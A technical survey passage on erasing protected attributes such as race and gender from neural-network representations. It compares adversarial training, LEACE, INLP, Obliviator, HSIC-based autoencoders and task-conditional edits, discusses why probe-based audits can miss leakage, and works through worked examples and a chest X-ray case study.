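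Suppose, for example, that the encoder stores race in one coordinate, positive for one group and negative for the other. Once the adversary has learned which sign goes with which group, training can lower its accuracy by swapping the signs. The adversary relearns the rule, and training swaps the signs again. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, but a new probe trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time. The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier tracks a changing encoder, so it can miss leakage, which depends on what any classifier could learn once the encoder stops changing.

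Elazar and Goldberg did not establish the cause in their own networks, but they tested two explanations. The first was that the encoder had removed race only from the tweets it trained on. They ruled this out by training new probes on 90% of those tweets and testing them on the rest, where accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four settings. The second was that rare words, which training adjusts less often, stayed informative about the author's group. The evidence supported this, since tweets for which ten probes consistently predicted the race label contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly.

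The probe did even better on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, identifying race with 59.7% accuracy.

### Stronger adversaries

If the adversary was too weak, a stronger one should close the gap. The researchers increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary brought the fresh probe's accuracy below 56.0%. For gender, 8,000 units cut it from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units cut it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary.

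Raising λ helped in some settings, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing. Using several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights, gave the best result for race. The probe scored 57.4% with two adversaries and 54.8% with five, but with ten the network could not learn the main task.

The researchers repeated the sentiment test on data where race and sentiment were correlated, with one group writing 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the fresh probe on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed just by predicting sentiment. The probe's accuracy was 60.6% with one ordinary adversary, between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger ones, and 58.6% with five together. No configuration removed all the information about race, and none was best in every setting.

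Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a representation can contain an attribute that the task classifier doesn't use. A successful fresh probe therefore doesn't prove that decisions depend on race. This is a fair objection to treating the 56.0% as evidence of biased decisions, but it doesn't make the adversary's score good evidence of removal. A new classifier trained on the same vectors could still use the attribute.

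### When a biased and a clean encoder get the same score

Kumar and colleagues also prove that an adversary's accuracy can fail as evidence of removal even when the encoder doesn't change. Under simplifying assumptions, if one encoder removes the attribute, another exists that keeps some of it, has the same adversary accuracy and does better on the main task. The four invented people below illustrate this. The clean score uses only the job coordinate, and the mixed score adds half the gender coordinate.

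| Person | Job coordinate | Gender coordinate | Clean score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |

Both scores put the four people in the same order, so the best adversary that predicts gender by comparing a score with a threshold is equally accurate on both. Each score separates surgeons from nurses perfectly, but the closest person is 1 unit from the boundary under the clean score and 1.5 under the mixed one (1.34 after scaling the mixed direction to length 1). Training that favours a wide margin between classes will therefore select the mixed score, which changes by a full unit if gender changes and the job does not.

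The theorem assumes linear classifiers and fixed features, so the researchers also tested ordinary networks on four datasets. To measure how much a network depended on the unwanted attribute, they took cases where the attribute's usual link with the task label is reversed and compared the network's accuracy with that of a classifier that does not use the attribute. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, adversarial training reduced the networks' dependence on negation words but didn't eliminate it. It produced no significant reduction on the other three datasets. When they started from a classifier that barely depended on negation words, adversarial training made it depend on them more.

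### Why a probe at chance can be guaranteed in advance

A common audit trains a linear probe on the edited vectors and checks that it does no better than chance. He and colleagues point out that a logistic probe cannot beat chance if it is trained and tested on the data used to compute LEACE's edit. The edit makes the group means equal, so a constant prediction is optimal on that data, and because the logistic loss is strictly convex, the fitted probe must give everyone the same score. He and colleagues measure the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Since every comparison is then a tie, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

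The result would be the same if a neural network could read the attribute perfectly from the edited vectors. The probability of passing is 1 whether or not the vectors leak the attribute to other probes or on other data, so passing is no evidence about either kind of leak. The check is still useful for finding software errors, because failing it would mean the edit or the probe was not working as intended.

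He and colleagues ran this audit on vectors that four image models produced from photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the attribute to erase.

| Probe | Data | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Same data used to compute the edit | exactly 0.5 in every case |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
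| Neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges are for averages across the pairs in each image model. Linear probes recovered a little information about the attribute when tested on new people, but changing the type of probe made far more of it recoverable. *FairSplit* (2026) found a similar contrast with another method, which divides an embedding into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. On vectors from the image model CLIP, linear probes predicted the attribute from the fair part with 50% to 64% accuracy (chance is 50%), but a neural network could recover it in every setting.

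### Why optimisation does not spoil a proof

A Goodhart effect requires a gap between the proxy and the goal. If the goal is that all groups have equal means, an edit that makes the means equal achieves it, whether or not the method was designed to do so. The theorem that equal means imply linear guardedness also still holds, because its proof doesn't rely on correlations observed in unedited embeddings. There is a gap when someone treats equal means as evidence of something the theorem doesn't cover, such as equal decisions or the failure of nonlinear probes.

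A test score has this gap from the start. The adversary's score of 49.0% described only one classifier, but the goal was for every classifier to fail. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg prove that if a vector reveals nothing about the protected attribute, decisions based on it satisfy demographic parity. Their experiments show that this premise is hard to establish, since even reducing an adversary to chance accuracy did not establish it.

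A proof can still be wrong, as in the same appendix's claim that equalized odds also follows because the data are balanced. The argument shows that the true positive rate and the false positive rate add up to the same total in both groups, then treats the rates themselves as equal across groups. Suppose the representation is a single bit that is always the right answer for group A and a coin flip for group B. With balanced data, half of each group gets a 1, so the bit reveals nothing about group membership. But a program that accepts everyone with a 1 has a true positive rate of 100% in group A and 50% in group B, and false positive rates of 0% and 50%. A reader can find this error by checking the proof, whereas no one could have told from the adversary's training record that a fresh probe would succeed.

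### Checks that keep their value

Elazar and Goldberg recommend training a new probe after the encoder is finished, preferably on unseen data. Such a probe can miss information that is present, so its score only sets a lower limit on leakage. But the score is informative if the same probe succeeds on representations from which nothing has been removed, where theirs scored 64.5%.

Some adversarially trained vectors do pass tests with fresh probes. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to summarise hospital records while an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from the vector at the last word of the input. With five equally common groups, guessing is right 20% of the time. On new patients, a fresh linear probe was right 20.3% of the time and a fresh neural network 20.6%. After fine-tuning without the adversary, the figures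 were 23.0% and 21.9%, so there had been little leakage to remove. The 95% interval for the linear probe was 18.8% to 21.9%, so more than half of the original linear leak could remain.

The adversary had worked on only one vector. A system might equally well store the average of the vectors for all the input words, and a linear probe on that average still identified race about 32% of the time. Continuing the same training also raised the neural network's accuracy on the targeted vector to 22.8%, so a result for one saved version of a model may not hold for a later one.

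Testing for a different kind of dependence helps more than adding probes of the same kind. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) trained representations to be independent of a protected attribute on a standard fairness dataset. Five kinds of probe, from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks, predicted the attribute with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. But among people with the same task label, a probe reached 0.85.

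The best measure for this purpose is one that the method's designers neither trained against nor chose to suit the method. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers rarely use such measures and that many papers introduce their own metric to show that their method works. Even an independent measure becomes weaker evidence if researchers use it to choose among results. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 23% on each of 20 versions of a model, where guessing would give 20%. With 2,500 test cases, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 21.4% on average. Reporting only that version's result would make the leak look about half its real size. Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing a version on one set of patients and reporting its leakage on another.

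## Bias as any statistical dependence on the group

Linear guardedness requires only that all groups have the same mean vector. Full independence requires them to have the same distribution of vectors, so that the proportion of women is the same in every region of the space. The standard measure of dependence is *mutual information*, which is V-information with no limit on the predictors. For a representation R and a protected attribute Z, it is

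I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H(Z) and H(Z | R) are the lowest average losses, in bits, that any predictor can reach without and with the vectors. Mutual information is zero exactly when R and Z are independent.

Two groups can have equal means even when the representation completely determines group membership, as in the earlier four-point example with group A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

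### Why independence protects against every later reader

Suppose a program computes something, D, from R. D could be a hiring decision, a predicted profession or another vector. The *data-processing inequality* states that I(D; Z) ≤ I(R; Z). To prove it, expand the information that R and D together carry about Z in two ways:

I(R, D; Z) = I(R; Z) + I(D; Z | R) = I(D; Z) + I(R; Z | D)

The program computes D from R alone, so once R is known, D adds no information about Z, and I(D; Z | R) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(D; Z) = I(R; Z) − I(R; Z | D). Because I(R; Z | D) can't be negative, I(D; Z) is at most I(R; Z).

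If the mutual information I(R; Z) between the representation R and the group Z is zero, then no neural network can extract the group from R, and every decision based on R alone satisfies demographic parity. This includes decisions made by picking the largest of several scores computed from R, which can reveal the group when the vectors are only linearly guarded.

If two groups have equal means, the means stay equal after any linear transformation, but a nonlinear one can make them differ. In the four-point example, the absolute value of the sum of the coordinates is 2 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, and one layer of a neural network can compute this value.

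The inequality applies only to readers who have no other information about the person. Suppose R is a fair coin flip, and a second record contains the same result for men and the opposite result for women. Each is independent of gender, but together they reveal it. The inequality also doesn't apply to an employer who sees an applicant's first name along with the vector.

### The most that an independent representation can keep

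Replacing every vector with zeros achieves independence but destroys everything useful. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on how much an edit can preserve. If a program computes R from the original vector X, and R is independent of Z, then

I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

The first equality holds because R depends on Z only through X, and carries no information about Z by itself.

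In the earlier example of 100 surgeons and 100 nurses, 85 of the surgeons and 9 of the nurses are men. If the vectors contain only occupation and gender, they hold 1.52 bits of information, of which a representation independent of gender can keep at most 0.53 bits. Occupation alone takes 1 bit, so no such representation can fully preserve it.

The paper's method reaches the upper limit on retained information when the groups have the same list of probabilities, even for different vectors. If group A has vectors x₁ and x₂ with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and group B has x₃ and x₄ with the same probabilities, the method can map x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. If the lists differ, it has to randomise some outputs and loses information. The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors and that their probabilities are known. For real embeddings, the paper had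 to estimate these probabilities from samples, so exact independence holds only if the estimates are right.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so some erasure methods minimise the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC) instead. Linear guardedness means that every coordinate has zero covariance with group membership. HSIC applies the same check to a large set of nonlinear functions of the vector, called features.

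A *kernel* makes this practical. It is a formula k(x, x′) for the similarity of two vectors, and it equals the dot product of their features, so a program never needs to write the features out. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the features of R and the features of Z. An estimate from n people is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

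K is the table of similarities between each pair of people's vectors, and L is the table of similarities between their group labels. H is the matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, which subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For two equally common groups, with label similarity 1 for the same group and 0 otherwise, this works out as

HSIC = (k_AA + k_BB − 2k_AB) / 8

where k_AA is the average similarity of two randomly chosen members of A, and k_AB that of a member of A and a member of B. HSIC is therefore positive when people resemble their own group more than the other group. For the four points and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1/4, k_AA and k_BB are 0.568 and k_AB is 0.368, so HSIC is 0.05. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, all three averages are zero and so is HSIC.

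With a *characteristic* kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. A small positive value is harder to interpret. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows that multiplying every vector by a number close to zero also brings HSIC close to zero, but doesn't change mutual information. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore rescale the vectors first.

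### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A linear erasure method can be applied to features computed with a kernel. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to gender in GloVe and BERT vectors. After ordinary linear erasure, a classifier with a nonlinear kernel still identified gender with over 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure prevented classifiers with the same kernel from identifying gender, but classifiers with other kernels could still do so.

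This is consistent with the theorem about characteristic kernels. The theorem is about the features of the edited vector, whereas the method edits the features themselves to make the groups' averages equal. Suppose the features of a point are (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). In the four-point example, the product x₁x₂ is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, so linear erasure deletes the third feature. The groups' averages are now equal, but the two remaining features are the original coordinates, and anyone can multiply them to recover the product.

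### How Obliviator works

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compute HSIC on the edited vector instead. Their method, Obliviator, trains a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each vector into an edited one, R, by minimising

HSIC(R, Z) − a HSIC(R, X) − b HSIC(R, Xᵢ) − c HSIC(R, Y)

X is the original vector, Xᵢ the encoder's current input, and Y the task label, such as a profession. The weights a, b and c set how strongly training preserves each. Users without task labels leave out the last term.

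These aims compete, and a single encoder didn't finish the job: its gender leakage fell at first and then levelled off above chance. Obliviator therefore alternates two steps:

1. Train an encoder on the current vectors with the loss above.
2. Look at the kernel features of its output that have zero covariance with the group. Keep those most strongly related to X, Xᵢ and Y, and use them as the input to a new encoder.

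The researchers tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies covering 28 professions, where always guessing "man" is right about 54% of the time. They tried to predict gender from the edited vectors with three runs of a neural network and seven settings of an SVM, and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT vectors already fine-tuned to predict professions, the best earlier method left gender accuracy 14 points above chance. On ordinary BERT vectors, where the erasure had no access to profession labels, the best earlier method left it 8 points above chance. Obliviator brought it close to chance in both settings.

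Erasing gender also made professions much harder to predict. Simai and colleagues report that after Obliviator had cut the accuracy of gender prediction on ordinary BERT vectors to about 56%, a new classifier predicted professions with about 61% accuracy if the erasure had used profession labels, and 56% if it had not. Profession accuracy on the unedited vectors was 80.5%.

Akbari and colleagues found that vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek, suffered "only mild degradation" when the erasure used profession labels. They conclude that the degradation depends on how a model's vectors combine gender with profession, not necessarily on a link between the two in the world. Simai and colleagues measured a larger drop on DeepSeek vectors, from 84.8% to between about 50% and 70%.

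The fairness results raise doubt about whether the erasure was complete. Under independence, a classifier would predict each profession equally often for men and women. On ordinary BERT vectors, the average difference between these rates was 0.0204 before Obliviator and 0.0147 after it. If the average weights all 28 professions equally, the remaining differences add up to 0.41. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could then guess gender correctly about 60% of the time, given equal numbers of men and women. By the data-processing inequality, someone with the vectors could guess at least as well. Akbari and colleagues don't say when during the erasure they took these measurements, so the vectors may have been only partly edited. The gap in true positive rates fell much further, from 0.157 to 0.046.

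### A theorem about autoencoders

Simai and colleagues instead preserve information with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a vector X into a code R and a decoder is trained to rebuild X from R. Here the decoder also receives the protected attribute Z, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(R, Z), and uses no task labels.

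The theorem assumes that some process generates X from Z and everything else, U. It requires that U be independent of Z, and that different combinations of U and Z always give different vectors. If the decoder then rebuilds X exactly and R is exactly independent of Z,

I(R; X) = H(X | Z) = H(U)

so the code keeps as much information about X as any independent code can. The proof uses the identity behind the ceiling, I(R; X) = H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z). Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero. Once Z is fixed, each value of U corresponds to one value of X, so H(X | Z) equals H(U).

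However, "everything else" may not be what a user wants to keep. Suppose men and women are equally common, 90% of the men are surgeons and 10% are nurses, and the reverse holds for the women. Let R record whether a person has the usual job for their gender. R is "yes" for 90% of each group, so it is independent of gender, and a decoder given R and gender can work out the job. R meets every condition of the theorem and keeps the maximum 0.47 bits. But surgeons and nurses are equally common among both the people marked "yes" and those marked "no", so R gives no information about a person's job unless their gender is also known.

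Trained encoders did far better than this. At about the same gender accuracy as Obliviator, the autoencoder's code allowed 74% accuracy on professions, a loss of 6 or 7 points. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because its conditions don't hold for the biographies, where professions are unevenly distributed between men and women. In a simulation, the researchers made one of three content coordinates increasingly dependent on the protected attribute. Leakage stayed at chance, and the code gradually lost the dependent coordinate but kept the other two.

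Reconstruction was not exact either. In a related experiment on steering a language model away from toxic text, replacing the model's internal vectors with the decoder's output raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, from 3.4 to 2,807. The researchers attributed this to reconstruction error because rebuilding the vectors without steering had a similar effect.

The code was not independent of race. The researchers tested for independence on two sets of tweets by comparing the HSIC between the code and the race label with its values under 500 random shuffles of the labels. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. If the code were independent of race, about 1 test in 20 would reject independence by chance.

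| Dataset and vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention, autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment, autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

HSIC fell at least 67-fold on both datasets, so the erasure removed most of the dependence that this measure detects. But some remained, and an auditor with only 1,000 tweets would not have detected it.

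### What a sample can prove

A successful probe proves dependence. If a probe identifies the group correctly for 60% of new people from two equally common groups, the mutual information between the representation and the group is at least 0.029 bits, apart from sampling error. A more accurate probe would raise this lower limit.

A probe's failure to predict the group doesn't put an upper limit on how much information about the group remains in the representation. When Akbari and colleagues tried erasing gender with a single, deeper encoder, their neural-network probes did no better than chance, but an SVM identified gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks matched the SVM only after the researchers passed the vectors through the second step of Obliviator. That step couldn't have added information about gender, so the networks had failed because they were hard to train on the encoder's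 output.

Using more probes helps, but no general test can reliably detect every substantial dependence from a finite sample. Suppose a test wrongly rejects independence at most, for example, 5% of the time. In *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) prove that, for continuous data and any sample size, there is a distribution with substantial dependence for which the test rejects independence barely more than 5% of the time.

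A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose the space is divided into a trillion equally likely cells and a coin flip assigns each cell to group A or B, so that a vector's cell determines the person's group. In a sample of 10,000 people, the chance that any two share a cell is about 0.005%. If no two do, the group labels look exactly like independent coin flips. Averaged over all possible assignments, the test therefore rejects independence at most 5.005% of the time, so for at least one assignment it rejects no more often than that. Yet someone who knows that assignment can read the group from every vector. Splitting each coordinate of a 300-dimensional vector in two already gives 2³⁰⁰ cells, so long vectors have room for such patterns.

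Berrett and colleagues also prove that for each distribution whose dependence a given test misses, a different test would detect it from a modest sample. An auditor's failure to find dependence is therefore weak evidence that a reader who knows what pattern to look for would also fail.

Tests can give guarantees if the dependence is smooth, meaning that nearby vectors have similar chances of belonging to each group. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume this. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary embeddings, where similar texts get similar vectors, but less safe after training against HSIC, which penalises smooth dependence most and so may leave irregular dependence.

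McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with high probability it is no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This doesn't prevent a proof that a representation leaks gender, because two groups allow at most 1 bit, but it does limit claims about how much information an edit preserved. With the 255,710 training biographies that *Null It Out* used, no such method could reliably certify that more than about 43 bits of the original vectors survived, although a vector of several hundred numbers can hold far more.

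McAllester and Stratos also prove that a sample of N has at least a 25% chance of missing an event whose probability is at most 1/N. This matters for audits because a test can miss rare leaks. If an edit leaves gender readable for one person in 10,000, a test on 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody affected. The mutual information would be at most about 0.0001 bits if everyone else's vectors reveal nothing, but the edit would not protect the people affected.

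Certifying an upper limit on dependence from a finite sample requires some restriction on the representation, on its readers or on the decisions they make. For example, if a representation can take only eight values, an auditor can count how often each group gets each value and, with a large sample, bound how far the groups differ.

### When a probe reads the wrong feature

A successful probe shows that the vectors depend on the group, but not which features create the dependence. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even when the features for the protected attribute are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest person, and the task features help predict the group of the people nearest the boundary.

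For example, suppose the first coordinate is job (positive for surgeons) and the second is gender (positive for men):

| Person | Original vector | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The gender coordinate alone separates men from women with a margin of 1. Giving job and gender equal weight increases the margin to 1.41, so the probe uses both. Removing the probe's direction, as INLP does, then damages the job coordinate. Before the edit, a classifier that read only this coordinate gave both surgeons a score of 1 and both nurses −1. After the edit, the male surgeon and the female nurse both score 0, and the two surgeons' scores differ only because of gender, so the classifier now depends on gender when it previously did not. Another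 round of INLP would remove the only dimension left.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, then applied INLP to the classifiers' vectors without retraining them. Because the classifiers did not use the attribute, removing it correctly should not have affected their accuracy. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the attribute was the presence of negation words, and accuracy fell to that of random guessing whenever the task was correlated with it. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

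Stopping INLP early, as users often do, could make a classifier depend more on the unwanted attribute. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. The two labels agreed 80% of the time. When accuracy began to fall, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

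Kumar and colleagues expect any method based on probes to have similar problems. LEACE doesn't train a probe. In the example, every combination of job and gender is equally common, so the group means differ only in the gender coordinate, and LEACE would leave the job coordinate unchanged. If most surgeons are men, the group means differ in the job coordinate too, and LEACE has to change it.

Whether removing job information is a mistake depends on the definition of bias. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only features that would change if the attribute changed, so for them any damage to the job coordinate is an error. If bias is instead any statistical dependence on gender, occupation information has to be removed even if no other trace of gender is left, because occupation alone predicts gender among the 100 surgeons and 100 nurses.

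## Independence in the whole population or within each task label

*Marginal independence* requires the vectors R to be independent of the protected attribute Z in the whole population, while *conditional independence* requires this only among people with the same task label Y. If occupation is correlated with gender, a representation that contains only occupation is biased under the first definition, but not under the second when Y is occupation. Conditional independence then allows the vectors to reveal as much about gender as occupation does, but no more.

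Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, connect each condition to a fairness criterion. By the data-processing inequality, marginal independence guarantees demographic parity for every decision based on the vectors alone. Conditional independence guarantees equalized odds. If male and female surgeons have the same distribution of vectors, and male and female nurses do too, a program that uses only the vectors to tell surgeons from nurses has the same true and false positive rates for men and women.

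Neither condition implies the other. The occupation-only representation is conditionally but not marginally independent of gender. The four equally likely points from earlier can show the reverse. Group A is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), group B is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. A representation that keeps only the second coordinate is marginally independent of group, because it is 1 for half of each group. But among people with a positive label, it is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so the label and the representation together determine the group.

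### Why a useful representation can't satisfy both

Suppose there are two groups and two labels. Let π_A and π_B be the shares of each group with a positive label, and let β = π_A − π_B. He and colleagues prove that the linear versions of the two conditions conflict whenever β isn't zero:

1. Assume that the mean vector depends only on the label. It is μ₁ for people with a positive label and μ₀ for people with a negative one, whichever group they belong to.
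2. The mean of group A is then π_A μ₁ + (1 − π_A) μ₀, and the mean of group B is π_B μ₁ + (1 − π_B) μ₀.
3. The difference between the group means is β(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so either β is zero or μ₁ equals μ₀. If μ₁ equals μ₀, the vectors carry no linear information about the task label either.

For example, suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B have a positive label, so β is 0.5. A representation that consists only of the label (1 or 0) has group means of 0.8 and 0.3. It predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.75, because a random member of A scores above a random member of B 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and ties 38% of the time, with ties counting half. In general, the label alone gives an AUROC of 1/2 + |β|/2. He et al. show that no score computed from a conditionally independent representation can have a higher AUROC.

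Nonlinear methods face the same conflict. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), applies the argument to probabilities instead of means. If a two-valued label depends on the group, a score can be independent of the group both overall and within each label only if it is independent of the label. Obliviator and the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues both aim for overall independence. If either achieved it while keeping any information about such a label, some group information would remain within the labels. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds that removing group information in both senses destroys all predictive signal when label rates differ between groups. It derives the best possible trade-offs between fairness and signal, and the gap in label rates determines how steep they are.

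With more than two labels, both conditions can hold. Suppose a score is 0 for everyone in job 1, a coin flip between 0 and 1 in job 2, and 1 for everyone in job 3. If group A is split 40%, 20% and 40% across the jobs and group B 20%, 60% and 20%, half of each group scores 1. The score is independent of the group overall and within each job, but still carries information about the job. In the biographies dataset, equal group means impose only one equation on the mean vectors of the 28 professions, so most of the differences between professions could remain.

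### Three edits of the same vectors

Because of this conflict, an erasure method for a two-label task has to choose a target. LEACE equalises the overall group means. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which also equalises the overall means but leaves the vectors' covariance with the task label unchanged. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant from He and colleagues, instead equalises the group means within each label.

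To compare them, suppose groups A and B are equally common, with the same label rates of 80% and 30%. Each vector has two coordinates, the label (1 or 0) and the group (1 for A, 0 for B). The table gives the first coordinate after each edit. It omits the second because, after each edit, that coordinate is either constant or a linear function of the first.

| Person | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
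|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| A, negative label | 0 | −0.25 | −0.52 | 0 |
| B, positive label | 1 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1 |
| B, negative label | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Means of A and B | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.8 and 0.3 |

LEACE makes the group coordinate constant. It also shifts group A down by 0.5 relative to group B on the label coordinate, because the two groups have different means there. A positive from A is then only 0.5 above a negative from B, instead of 1. The shift also adds group information to the label coordinate, which previously had none beyond the label itself, since positives now score 0.75 in A and 1.25 in B.

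The smaller difference matters once scores are noisy. A formula derived by He and colleagues applies to scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread. Suppose such a score ranks a positive above a negative 90% of the time, both within each group and across groups. If LEACE's shift is the only change, this rate falls to 74% for a positive from A and a negative from B, and rises to 97% for a positive from B and a negative from A. With these label rates, the first kind of pair makes up 57% of all positive–negative pairs and the second only 6%, so the overall AUROC for the task falls from 0.90 to about 0.81.

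SPLINCE restores the covariance with the label by stretching LEACE's output, which also stretches the gap between the groups within each label from 0.5 to 0.67. Retraining an unregularised linear classifier undoes the stretch, so for linear classifiers the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE matters only if the classifier is already trained or its training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE harms main-task performance less than other methods do on the biographies and on a pronoun-resolution test. But SPLINCE has the same target as LEACE, so the proof applies to it too. Because it preserves the linear task signal, some linear group information must remain within the labels whenever β isn't zero.

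TC-LEACE uses LEACE's formula but removes the directions correlated with the group among positives and among negatives, so it can remove two directions instead of one. In the example, it leaves the label coordinate unchanged and replaces the group coordinate with a value that depends only on the label. The data owner needs group and task labels to compute the edit, but can then apply it to new people without either.

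When β is zero, the two targets no longer conflict, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. In the four-point example, half of each group has a positive label and LEACE changes nothing. Within each label, however, a linear classifier can identify the group perfectly from the second coordinate.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

In their main test, He and colleagues suppose that a hospital shares vectors representing chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. They used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77 and the diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

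The table gives AUROCs on new patients for vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The "same diagnosis" rows compare only patients with the same label, and the probes in those rows also receive the diagnosis.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
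| Tube, all patients, best probe | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE's edit, a probe for the tube still reached an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A plausible audit would miss this if it only tested all patients together, because the best probe there reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. An AUROC above 0.886 would prove that the vectors reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does, but a lower one doesn't rule this out, because an edit can disrupt comparisons between patients with different diagnoses and leave those within a diagnosis intact.

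The same audit would rank the two edits wrongly. TC-LEACE has the higher probe AUROC across all patients because it deliberately keeps the link between tube and diagnosis. Within a diagnosis, the best probe did about equally well after either edit. Linear pneumothorax detectors lost 76% less accuracy after TC-LEACE than after the other edit.

LEACE reduced detection performance most for patients with both pneumothorax and a tube, as the theory predicts. Before the edit, the linear detector separated them from patients with neither with an AUROC of about 0.95, partly because the tube itself indicates the diagnosis. The AUROC fell to about 0.61 after LEACE and to 0.89 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE also did better for patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who had no tube to act as a shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.808 after LEACE and to 0.854 after TC-LEACE.

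TC-LEACE's guarantee held only roughly on new patients. The linear probe's 0.624 is slightly worse than with LEACE. The difference came from patients without pneumothorax, only about 100 of whom had a tube in the data used to compute the edit. To separate this sampling problem from the conflict between the targets, the researchers also computed both edits on the same vectors that the hospital would release. After LEACE, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it was 0.502 and 0.483, about the same as guessing. The neural network still reached 0.655 within diagnoses, so matching the target to the task did not stop nonlinear probes.

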